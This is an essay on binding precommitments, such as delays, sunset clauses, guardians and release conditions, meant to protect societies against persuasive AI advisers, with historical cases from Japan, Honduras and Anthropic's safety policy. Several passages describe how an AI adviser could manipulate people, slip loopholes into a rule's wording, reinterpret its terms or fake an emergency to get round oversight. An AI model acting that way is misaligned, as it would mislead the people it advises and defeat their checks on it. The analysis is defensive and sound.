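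The table applies these ideas to six cases.

| Action | Cost of going back | Chance of going back after a mistake | Suitable binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna stops eating chicken | Almost none | High | None |
| A country stops licensing new farms | Moderate | High | An end date unless voters renew the halt |
| Anna gives away her house | Most of her wealth | Low | A delay, partly without her adviser, and an outside reviewer |
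| A country hands its courts to an AI system | High, and rising as judges lose practice | Uncertain | A fixed term and approval by two bodies with different advisers |
| Humanity sends settlers to another star | Probably prohibitive | Almost none | A small trial, a long delay and a supermajority in bodies with different advisers |
| A country cuts its aid a little each year | Almost none | Lower after each cut | A full review once the total change passes a set limit |

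The scheme gives no clear answer for gradual changes of value, like the cuts in aid. To estimate r, people would have to predict what their successors will want and how often they will recognise a mistake. If nobody wants to go back, they may have lost sight of something important, or the change may have been right, as the rejection of child labour was. A review makes people look at the whole change, but they will judge it by the values they have by then.

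The reversibility test also does not settle what to do when both acting and waiting could cause irreversible harm. A strong binding against either option favours the other, so people have to compare the two on their merits, using judgement that the adviser may already have influenced.

The formula also assumes that people can measure every loss on one scale. Sunstein argues that when people call the extinction of tigers irreversible, they often mean that tigers are unique and that nothing could make up for losing them. If a society had to choose between losing a species and leaving some people in slavery for another generation, it might have no defensible way to put a number on either loss.

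## Who may lift the binding

In Homer's *Odyssey*, wax protects Ulysses' sailors from the Sirens' song, but it also keeps them from hearing Ulysses. When he signals with his eyebrows that he wants them to free him, two of them tie him tighter, as he had ordered. They would have done the same if he had been trying to warn them about a rock ahead.

The guardian of a binding against persuasion faces the same dilemma. The guardian has to hear a new argument to judge whether it justifies lifting the rule, but an argument that has misled everyone else may mislead the guardian too. An independent psychiatrist assessing Eva does not run this risk, because examining her will not make the psychiatrist manic.

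Homer's sailors untie Ulysses after they have rowed past the Sirens. They can see when that has happened without having to hear or judge the song. A society has no comparable sign that an adviser's influence over it has ended.

It could avoid the dilemma by letting nobody lift the rule. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster quotes Spinoza's defence of laws so firm that even a king can't repeal them. Spinoza's example comes from the Book of Daniel, where officials who want to destroy Daniel persuade King Darius to decree that for thirty days nobody may pray to anyone but the king. Daniel prays as usual. Darius spends the day looking for a way to save him, but Persian law allows none, and he has to send Daniel to the lions. The story counts against such laws, because the officials had persuaded the king before he signed, and the law then stopped him from correcting his mistake.

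### The authority of the earlier self

In a 2026 essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc says he likes to ask his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, argues that the earlier self has authority only if its instructions are a better expression of the values the person still holds than the later instructions are. Ulysses at the mast presumably still wants to get home to his wife, so his sailors should follow his earlier order. *Consent to Ulysses Contracts* sets a different limit, under which earlier consent stays valid only while the person's reasons for giving it still apply and the person is unable to respond to them.

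Both accounts fit Eva during mania. Under either, though, Anna could usually lift her binding whenever she liked, because she may sincerely hold her new values and can still discuss her old reasons.

A binding can still be useful if the person who made it can lift it. Schaab argues in *Binding Oneself* that duties to oneself can bind even though one's present self may waive them. If Anna has bound herself to write to her sister before giving away the house, she can still release herself, but she can't do it without noticing.

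### Jefferson and Madison

A society's binding also covers people who had no part in making it. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson argued that no generation may bind the next. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning they may use it and enjoy what it produces while they live. In his view, their laws lose authority once most of the adults who could have agreed to them are dead. From a French mortality table, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would die within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every law and constitution expires after that time.

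In a society with steady births where everyone lived to 83, the same calculation would give 31 years. The calculation fails for some populations that might take part in a long reflection. If people stopped dying of old age, a rule might never expire. If people could copy digital minds, newcomers might outnumber the rule's makers within a year, but the term would stay the same because it depends only on deaths. It would fit Jefferson's purpose better to end a rule when the people who could have voted on it are no longer a majority.

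Jefferson thought the power to repeal old laws would leave later generations free only if a majority could always get its way without obstruction. In practice, he argued, representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and bribery corrupts them. A law that expires by itself is therefore much easier to get rid of than one that needs a repeal.

Madison replied the following February, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the same obstacles could prevent people from renewing a good law. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so they would vanish if those laws were not renewed, and people would fight over what should replace them. Even the risk of this would reduce the value of property as the renewal date approached. A constitution that needed regular renewal would encourage factions and lose the respect that comes with age, and it might leave the country without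 a government.

Madison also argued that later generations owe a debt to earlier ones, because the living have a claim to the earth in its natural state but also benefit from improvements made by the dead. For example, a country may borrow to repel an invasion that would have harmed its people for generations. He thought such obligations were fair as long as they did not exceed what the earlier generation had provided. In the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, the legal scholar Ilan Wurman counts the US Constitution among these improvements.

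A useful test of a civilisation-wide binding is whether later people would have reason to respect it. They would have some reason to respect a ban on launching ships that nobody can call back, because it would preserve a choice they would otherwise lose. The Corwin Amendment would have left them an injustice with no benefit to offset it.

Madison's other argument is that people tacitly accept existing laws unless they explicitly dissent. If this did not count as consent, he wrote, majority rule itself could bind people born after its adoption only if each of them expressly agreed to it on becoming an adult. This argument is hard to answer, but silence is weak evidence of consent when objecting is pointless. Under a two-thirds rule, 60 per cent of voters might oppose a law for decades and eventually stop saying so. An adviser could also persuade them that the question was closed.

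Madison did not reject Jefferson's principle altogether. He would have liked Congress to keep it in view as a "salutary curb" on the burdens that one generation imposes on another.

### Six possible guardians

The table compares six candidates for deciding when a society's binding should end.

| Guardian | Who appoints it | What it can know | How an adviser could capture it | A sound change it might refuse |
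|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present majority | The electorate decides for itself | Whatever the public has heard | By persuading most voters | Pay for digital minds, if voters benefit from their unpaid work |
| Court | Usually politicians | The law, briefs and expert evidence | Through briefs and scholarship that it helped to write | A reform that conflicts with a mistaken founding principle |
| Panel kept away from the adviser | A lottery | Written arguments and facts that members can check | Through friends or whoever prepares the documents | One whose justification unaided people can't follow |
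| Later generation | Nobody | How the rule has worked in practice | By teaching its members as children | Relief for those who will die before it can decide |
| Automatic expiry | The authors of the rule | Only the date | By persuading people to renew a bad rule or let a good one lapse | Anything proposed before the date |
| Another AI system | Its developer or the government that hires it | Patterns across millions of conversations | Through shared errors in training | A view so unusual that it resembles manipulation |

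The present majority has the best democratic claim to decide whether to lift the rule, but the rule is meant to restrain that same majority. If the majority can lift the rule at once, the rule does little more than make people stop and think. A court can resist a majority, as courts that enforce eternity clauses do, but its judges may read the same arguments as everyone else and be persuaded by them too.

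A panel can partly escape the guardian's dilemma by controlling how its members hear an argument. Suppose a lottery picks 90 people and randomly assigns 30 to each of three groups. One group talks to the adviser, one reads written arguments of equal length for and against release, and one receives only the factual evidence. If 22 members of the conversation group favour release, compared with 9 of the readers and 8 of those given only the evidence, the adviser's way of presenting the case probably explains most of the difference. That explanation is plausible for present systems, since the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed.

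The comparison could also count against a good argument, because people sometimes understand an idea only after asking questions about it. The readers should therefore be able to question human experts on both sides.

Another AI system could follow arguments that such a panel can't. In an exchange with Dai, Christiano argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. If an attacker picks the natural-sounding remark that will most push a person towards some conclusion, an equally capable defender can predict that effect too. After several such remarks, the defender should notice that the errors all push the same way.

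But Christiano also saw a gap in this defence. The defender sees only the remarks the attacker chose, not the ones it rejected, so it can't always tell whether someone is steering the conversation or the conclusion is right. Dai's main worry was a false philosophical claim that neither the person nor their AI could recognise as false. An AI guardian is better suited to warning people about patterns than to making the final decision.

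### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The Sedition Act of 1798 shows why such a clause is valuable. The act made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the American government, and the authorities used it to jail opposition editors, who were among the people most likely to argue for its repeal. The act expired under its sunset clause on 3 March 1801, the day before Jefferson became president.

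A sunset clause achieves less if legislators renew laws readily. In 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act set 16 surveillance provisions to expire in 2005. Congress briefly extended the deadline, then made 14 of the provisions permanent in 2006.

MacAskill wants major new institutions to need reauthorisation after a set period, including any that govern a project to build superintelligence. His example in *How to make the future better* is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global satellite communications network. Countries founded it in 1964 under interim agreements, which stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them in 1973. Members could therefore renegotiate the terms without the gap in government that Madison feared. However, whoever benefits from the interim terms has a reason to delay replacing them.

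*Bootstrapping to viatopia* applies the idea to a global convention that has one month to write a constitution for a world with advanced AI. The delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year, then renegotiate, and repeat for as long as they need. This arrangement suits people who don't know how much time they need, but it gives a persuader a new chance every year. The temporary constitution would need a rule for what happens if the delegates fail to agree.

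Jefferson's solution therefore works best when a lapse would do little harm. Parliament can pass a ban on new farms again if it expires by accident, but if a ban on launching starships lapses for a week, somebody may launch one in that time.

### Release conditions written in advance

People can make a guardian's task easier by deciding beforehand what would justify release. One possible condition is agreement between groups that used different advisers or none. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives this some theoretical support. In its mathematical model, a person who consults several AI systems with different wrong goals can do as well as someone with one perfectly aligned system, provided some weighted mix of those goals approximates the person's own. But the person in the model reasons perfectly from the evidence, and no mix of advisers will correct a bias they all share.

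Requiring the agreement of a group without an adviser blocks more unsound changes, but also many sound ones. In the earlier example of two bodies with independent advisers, 81 per cent of sound changes and 4 per cent of unsound ones passed. Suppose a third group, which has no adviser, must also agree. It accepts only 40 per cent of sound changes, because it often can't follow the reasoning, and 10 per cent of unsound ones. If it judges independently of the others, about 32 per cent of sound changes and 0.4 per cent of unsound ones pass.

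If sound and unsound proposals are equally common, adding the third group is worthwhile only when an unsound change does at least 13.5 times as much harm as a sound one does good. That could be true of launching starships but probably not of a temporary halt on new farms.

Before they hear the adviser, people can also specify the evidence they would accept. Clara might write that she will reconsider her view of chickens if two independent laboratories find that injured birds choose food containing painkillers. The adviser can't then talk her into accepting weaker evidence without her noticing. But she can't list reasons that nobody has thought of yet, so meeting her listed conditions shouldn't be the only way to release her.

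In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether these conditions hold, or when. A law would have to specify both, and it should rely less on public support, which is easy to measure but which a persuasive AI could produce.

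Christiano suggests relaxing some restrictions once people have shown enough competence, which would require a way to test it. Examiners could mix sound and unsound arguments on questions with known answers and require people to accept most of the sound ones and reject most of the others. People who refused to change their minds about anything would fail. Passing would be only indirect evidence of competence on moral questions.

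Any such test also gives power to whoever writes it. Until the 1960s, officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting. A safer version would test a random sample of the population and keep or lift the rule for everybody based on the results, so that nobody would lose a vote by failing.

The most speculative condition is approval by a model of the person as they were before exposure. Dai considered a similar idea in his exchange with Christiano. Each person's AI would predict what other people might naturally say and treat unexpected statements as a sign that an AI had manipulated the speaker. If Anna had made a model of herself before first consulting her adviser, her sister could ask it whether to release the house.

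The guardian's dilemma applies to the model too. If it hasn't been given the adviser's argument, it will only repeat Anna's old view, and if it has, the argument may persuade it just as it persuaded her. But the model, unlike Anna, could be given the argument many times with no memory of having seen it before. Her sister could run it 1,000 times, with the adviser arguing for the gift in half the runs and against it in the rest. If the model agreed nine times out of ten whichever side the adviser took, the adviser's skill would explain most of the result.

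It would be very hard to check whether the model's views changed as Anna's would have. Dai also pointed out that people's views develop naturally, so the models would have to predict that development. Moral progress could then depend more on what the models predicted than on what people thought. Someone's own AI might warn them that mentioning an original idea would make other people's systems suspicious. If the models were wrong at the start, people might be unable to fix them, because a sincere attempt to improve a model would look like an attack.

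### One binding from adoption to release

Suppose a world assembly fears that advisers will talk people into settling other stars for bad reasons. It adopts a ban with these terms.

| Part of the rule | Terms |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Nobody may launch a settlement ship that they can't recall |
| Guardian | A new panel of 99 people, picked by lot for each review, who use no AI adviser on the question for three months |
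| Release conditions | Two assemblies with advisers from different developers approve, and a trial settlement on Mars has governed itself for ten years |
| Votes needed in each assembly | Two-thirds at the first review, 60 per cent at the second and a simple majority from the third |
| Review dates | Every ten years |
| Default | The ban continues until the next review |

The ban continues by default because anyone with a ship ready could launch it on the day the ban lapsed. The threshold for ending the ban falls over time as a concession to Jefferson. After 30 years, when about half the adults who adopted the ban will have died, a simple majority of the living can end it.

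At the first review, 71 per cent of one assembly and 52 per cent of the other vote for release. The second assembly's adviser has pointed out that settlers might never be able to report a mistake. The ban stays in place, and the Mars settlement opens two years later.

After 20 years, 68 and 63 per cent vote for release, which is enough. But the settlement has governed itself for only eight years, so the panel refuses. At the third review, 64 and 57 per cent vote for release and the settlement is 18 years old. The panel checks the votes, the advisers' contracts and the settlement's records, then lifts the ban.

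The two assemblies hear the arguments about whether settling the stars is right, and the panel judges only whether they reached their conclusion in the required way. This keeps the panel away from the persuader, but it also means the panel will approve a bad conclusion if both advisers share the same error.

If the case for launching was already sound at the first review, the ban delayed the launch by 20 years. Christiano guesses that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the value of settling space, so the protection would be well worth the delay. The same delay in ending chicken farming would be very hard to defend, because people kill more than 70 billion chickens a year.

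Each review is also another chance to make a mistake. Suppose every review independently approves 81 per cent of sound proposals and 4 per cent of unsound ones. After three reviews, more than 99 per cent of sound proposals will have passed, but so will about 12 per cent of unsound ones. After 100 reviews, about 98 per cent of unsound proposals will have passed. A reflection lasting 1,000 years therefore could not rely on a review every decade unless people became much better at judging the question. Lengthening the interval after the first few reviews would make sense.

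### Rule by the past and early release

People who fear that past decisions will bind later generations forever would probably want the ban to lapse unless each generation renewed it. Jefferson called enforcing a law beyond its natural term "an act of force, and not of right". Others, who fear ending the ban too early, would keep it until the conditions for lifting it were met, however long that took.

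Jefferson's principle supports early release less than it seems to. Someone who holds land in usufruct may farm it but may not ruin it for the next holder. A generation that sends out ships it can't recall, or permanently hands its government to an AI system, binds its successors more tightly than a ban on these acts would, so the principle supports keeping such a ban. It does not support keeping a rule that protects chicken farming from reform, because keeping that rule also does irreversible harm.

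The two sides also disagree about whether later people will judge better. Dai suspects that standards of reasoning can drift at random and that competition between societies has so far limited this drift. If AI removes that pressure, later guardians may judge worse than the people who adopted the rule. Christiano sees little evidence that such decline would be both widespread and permanent. His view is a reason to leave the decision to later generations, while Dai's is a reason to decide sooner or make the rule very hard to lift. Dai grants that he has no direct evidence about the far future.

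Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* defends early agreements between rivals. Such a deal is worthless to the weaker country if a later majority in the stronger one can cancel it. Jefferson would object that the later majority never agreed to the deal. Requiring the weaker country's consent for release would protect it, but would also let its government hold people born long afterwards in the stronger country to terms they had never accepted.

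## Persuasion aimed at lifting or reinterpreting the rule

A binding may only change what a persuader has to argue about. An adviser that can persuade people to settle other stars may also be able to convince them that their ban on settlement ships was a mistake, or that it never covered the ship about to launch. The world assembly's ban could fail at six points: the original decision and its wording, the vote to lift it, the meaning of its key terms, the choice of guardians, exceptions for emergencies, and the rule for amending rules.

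Bindings have already failed at several of these points in Japan, in Honduras and at the AI company Anthropic. The causes were political pressure, self-interest and competition, and AI persuasion played no known part. These cases show where bindings are weak, but not how far an AI adviser could exploit the weakness.

### The wording and the vote

An adviser can influence a rule before anyone adopts it. If the assembly asks for help with drafting, the adviser might suggest the term "settlement ship", which leaves out an automated probe carrying frozen embryos. It might also recommend a ban so strict that people will soon want it lifted. Anna can have someone check whether her adviser helped write her binding, but a world assembly would struggle to find drafters who had used no adviser.

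The vote to lift the ban is the obvious target, and thresholds, delays and separate bodies mostly protect that vote. The adviser can argue that the people who adopted the ban were frightened and knew less, or that no generation may bind the next, without having to argue that settling the stars is good. Such arguments may be right, and Jefferson sincerely believed the second, so a guardian can't dismiss them just because they help a persuader. If the vote is very hard to win, a persuader has more reason to look for a less protected target.

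### Reading the words differently

Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war and the use of force to settle international disputes. Amending it takes two-thirds of all members in each house of parliament and a majority in a referendum. On 1 July 2014, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's cabinet changed what the article allows by reinterpreting it, without amending the text.

*Cabinet Decision on Development of Seamless Security Legislation to Ensure Japan's Survival* (Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet, 2014) sets out the reasoning. Article 9 appears to prohibit all use of force, but the constitution also protects people's right to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. Japanese governments had therefore long accepted that the country could use the minimum force necessary against an attack that threatened to overturn those rights, but only if the attack was on Japan itself.

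Abe's cabinet said it was keeping this "basic logic" but that new weapons, terrorism and shifts in world power had changed the facts. It argued that an attack on a country with close ties to Japan could now threaten Japan's survival, and that Japan could then use force if it had no other suitable way to repel the attack. In September 2015, parliament passed laws to put this into effect. According to *Japan's Strategic Trajectory and Collective Self-Defence* (2017), these laws allowed Japan to use force without being under direct attack for the first time since the war.

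The cabinet admitted that it had looked for a new interpretation because the old one might not allow a sufficient response to threats. Abe (2014) told a press conference that this was not an abstract discussion about whether the constitution permits collective self-defence (defending another country that is under attack). According to an analysis from the Tokyo Foundation, the new reading "neatly skirts" that question.

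Defenders of the decision argued that the old limit had always depended on how much force Japan's defence required, so new threats could change the answer. They have a point, because any guardian of a rule must apply old words to new facts. But an adviser trying to get around the ban on settlement ships could use the same reasoning. It could agree that the ban exists to keep a way back, then argue that better radio links now make a ship recallable as long as the crew has promised to return when told to. This would bypass the ban without a vote to lift it, so the ban's release conditions would never apply.

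### Choosing the guardians

Honduras had one of the world's strictest limits on presidential terms. Its 1982 constitution allowed each president a single four-year term, and Article 374 forbade any amendment of that limit. Anyone who tried to change it would lose office and be barred from holding it for ten years. Marsteintredet (2015), in *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions*, adds that people who promoted re-election could lose their citizenship and face five to ten years in prison.

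In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya planned a non-binding vote on whether to call an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents accused him of trying to remove the term limit, but he never admitted to this. Soldiers put him on a plane to Costa Rica, and Congress declared that he had forfeited his office by violating the rule.

Six years later, on 22 April 2015, the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court set the term limit aside, although nobody had amended it. A former president and a group of legislators from the ruling National Party had asked it to do so. Landau's *Honduras* (2015) explains that Congress had illegally replaced four of the chamber's five judges in late 2012, after they struck down a police law. Many of the politicians who had defended the limit in 2009 now wanted it removed. Juan Orlando Hernández, who led Congress when it replaced the judges, was president by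 then, and he won a disputed second term in 2017.

Hernández's party had chosen most of the judges who lifted the rule, so it did not need to persuade the public or the previous judges.

The chamber argued mainly that the ban violated free speech and other human rights, and that it had once protected democracy but was no longer necessary because power had changed hands peacefully since 1982. Landau calls the legal analysis strikingly weak. The judges borrowed from a doctrine like the one India's Supreme Court uses to strike down amendments, but the term limit was part of the original text. Landau, Dixon and Roznai (2019), in *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution?*, use the case to ask whether judges should ever be able to strike down part of an original constitution. If they can, courts could use a doctrine that protects eternity clauses to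 remove those clauses.

The chamber had a better argument about the penalties. Threatening people with prison for promoting re-election stops them from explaining why the rule might be mistaken, much like the wax in the *Odyssey*. A truth commission had also recommended in 2011 that Honduras remove its unamendable clauses. But the judges could have struck down the penalties and kept the term limit.

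Guardians don't always give way. In 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped President Álvaro Uribe from holding a referendum that would have let him run for a third straight term. One difference is that Colombia's Congress had not recently replaced most of the judges.

### Emergencies and a dropped pledge

Most bindings need an exception for emergencies. If an asteroid were about to destroy the Earth, few people would want to wait ten years for the next review of the ban on settlement ships. An adviser can exploit such an exception by making a situation look like an emergency, which also leaves people less time to check the adviser's claims.

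Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks first published in September 2023, shows how an exception can grow. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures.

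Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how the exception changed across three versions of the policy. The first allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second extended this to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The third, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now promises a delay only when it has a significant lead or when all its leading competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

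According to the policy, if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also said that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic therefore also had an incentive to reinterpret the policy's key terms.

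Anthropic also oversaw the policy that bound it. Under the current version, the officer who interprets the policy can propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May 2026.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy never tied Anthropic to the mast, because the company could always revise it. He accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression that it did. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them to a mast.

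Karnofsky argues that rigid promises can hold people to the wrong thing when the world changes quickly. He thinks it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not that every policy should be hard to change. This is the right aim, but it requires someone who can tell good reasons from bad ones, which a persuasive adviser makes harder. Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. That is a good reason to drop an empty promise, but it also suggests that a company's promise to itself offers little protection once keeping it becomes burdensome.

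### Amending the amendment rule

A persuader who can't meet the conditions of an amendment rule may try to change the rule instead. The legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that this involves a contradiction. Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out the argument, which here concerns a country that replaces a two-thirds rule with a simple-majority rule:

1. An amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds approve it.
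2. Two-thirds have approved the new rule.
3. The new rule is therefore valid, so an amendment is valid if and only if a simple majority approves it.

The conclusion contradicts the first step, because each rule is presented as the only way to make a valid amendment. If lawful change has to follow from existing law by valid reasoning, an amendment rule can't lawfully replace itself. The natural reply is that the two rules apply at different times. Ross's defenders can answer that the new rule gets all its authority from the old one, so the argument for it still needs the old rule as a premise.

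If lawmakers followed Ross's logic, a two-thirds rule would be perfectly binding. But Suber counts 47 American states that have amended their own amendment clauses, and no court has struck down any of those changes. He thinks the paradox is real but the law can tolerate it, because law is whatever people accept as law.

*A Fossilised Constitution?* (2004) calls the two-step repeal that the Corwin Amendment left open a "double amendment". Drafters can try to block it by making the clause that bars amendment also protect itself. Suber gives the example "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended" in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*.

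If Suber is right about acceptance, even that sentence holds only while officials and citizens treat it as binding. Ecuador's constitution seemed to require a referendum to abolish presidential term limits, but Landau reports that in 2014 its Constitutional Court let the president use an easier procedure that involved only Congress. An adviser could weaken people's acceptance of a rule without anyone proposing an amendment.

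### How the weak points add up

Once the assembly has adopted its ban, five of the six points remain. If each fails with a chance of 0.1, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

A binding with five fairly reliable safeguards is therefore unreliable, because a persuader has to defeat only one of them. Strengthening the most visible safeguard doesn't help much. If the assembly ruled out any vote to lift the ban, as an eternity clause does, there would still be a 34 per cent chance that at least one of the other four safeguards would fail.

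The risk of repeal also builds up over time. A rule with a 2 per cent chance of repeal each year has a 64 per cent chance of repeal within 50 years. For a 90 per cent chance of surviving a 1,000-year reflection, a rule would need a yearly chance of repeal of about one in 9,500. In practice the yearly chance would vary, falling if people grow attached to an old rule and rising if advisers become more persuasive. Some repeals would be moral learning, so a low chance of repeal is not always good.

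### When moving the argument helps

A failed ban does harm only if somebody also wants to launch. If w is the chance that an adviser wrongly convinces people to launch, and f is the chance that the ban then fails, the chance of a mistaken launch is w × f. With w at 0.2 and f at 0.41, the ban reduces that chance from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent.

But f may be much higher than 0.41 once most people want to launch, because they will welcome any argument for getting round the ban. If each of the five points then fails half the time, f is about 0.97, and the chance of a mistaken launch is still 19 per cent. In that case, the objection that a binding only moves persuasion elsewhere is correct.

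A binding can keep f low by narrowing the question the persuader can argue about. Engineers can check whether a ship carries enough fuel to return, whatever they think about settling the stars. A precise definition also makes loopholes easier to find, as with the probe carrying embryos. Karnofsky warns that people who find a safety rule unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its spirit.

Publicity lets critics point out what an argument has left out. Japan's cabinet published its reasoning and Anthropic published its new policy, but both changes still went ahead. Publicity probably helps most when critics can take the matter to court or force a vote.

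Slower procedures can make replacing the guardians less useful. If new Honduran judges had been unable to rule on the term limit for their first five years, the National Party would have gained less from choosing them. The assembly can also leave the decision to people less exposed to the adviser, such as its panel, and ask them only whether the release conditions hold.

A sufficiently persuasive adviser can defeat all of these measures if everyone involved depends on it. The engineers may use its fuel calculations, critics may get their objections from it, and the panel's members may have consulted it for years before their three months away. The measures work better if the people who check the adviser's claims have other sources of information and nothing to gain from the launch. The measures would probably work fairly well against current systems, which beat Hackenburg and colleagues'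 debaters only by writing more. Nobody knows whether they would work against a much better persuader.

### Competition from people without a binding

People may also abandon a binding commitment because those without one do better. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study this in a mathematical model where people meet in random pairs and AI agents act for them. Each person can cooperate or take advantage of the other. Some people are selfish, while others are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if they expect the same in return. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is.

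Before acting, each person chooses a moral AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or defect. The other person sees the choice, so choosing the moral AI is a credible promise to cooperate.

In the paper's numerical example, two people each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. Someone who exploits a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators. Without the moral AI, there are too few of them for cooperation to be worth the risk, so everyone gets 1. When the moral AI becomes available, 70 per cent of conditional cooperators adopt it in the model. Conditional cooperators then get about 1.3 on average. Selfish people get about 2.1, because they keep the unconstrained AI and exploit those who have bound themselves.

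Both groups are better off at first. But the model assumes that whichever type earns more becomes more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls. As that share approaches one in six, use of the moral AI falls to zero and cooperation ends. Without the moral AI, the share would have stayed at 40 per cent.

The result can change if people are free to refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI. In one possible outcome, everybody, including selfish people, adopts the moral AI, and conditional cooperators no longer fall behind. Other outcomes still favour selfish people, and the model doesn't predict which will occur.

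Ao and Wu's model is theoretical, and its moral AI binds people to cooperate rather than protecting them against persuasion. Their result is relevant to a binding only if others can gain from the bound party's restraint. Anna loses nothing to her neighbours if she waits a year before giving away her house. But a country that delays its settlement ships may lose the nearest stars to a country that doesn't, so its citizens would have a reason to lift the ban even if no adviser argued for lifting it.

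Anthropic responded to competition by making its promise to delay depend on what other companies do. A conditional promise is easier to keep, but unless Anthropic is well ahead, one careless competitor is enough to release it from the promise. Countries that adopt the ban on settlement ships could instead refuse to trade with any country that doesn't, much as people in the model refuse partners with an unconstrained AI. This would work only if enough countries joined early, while the others still needed to trade with them.
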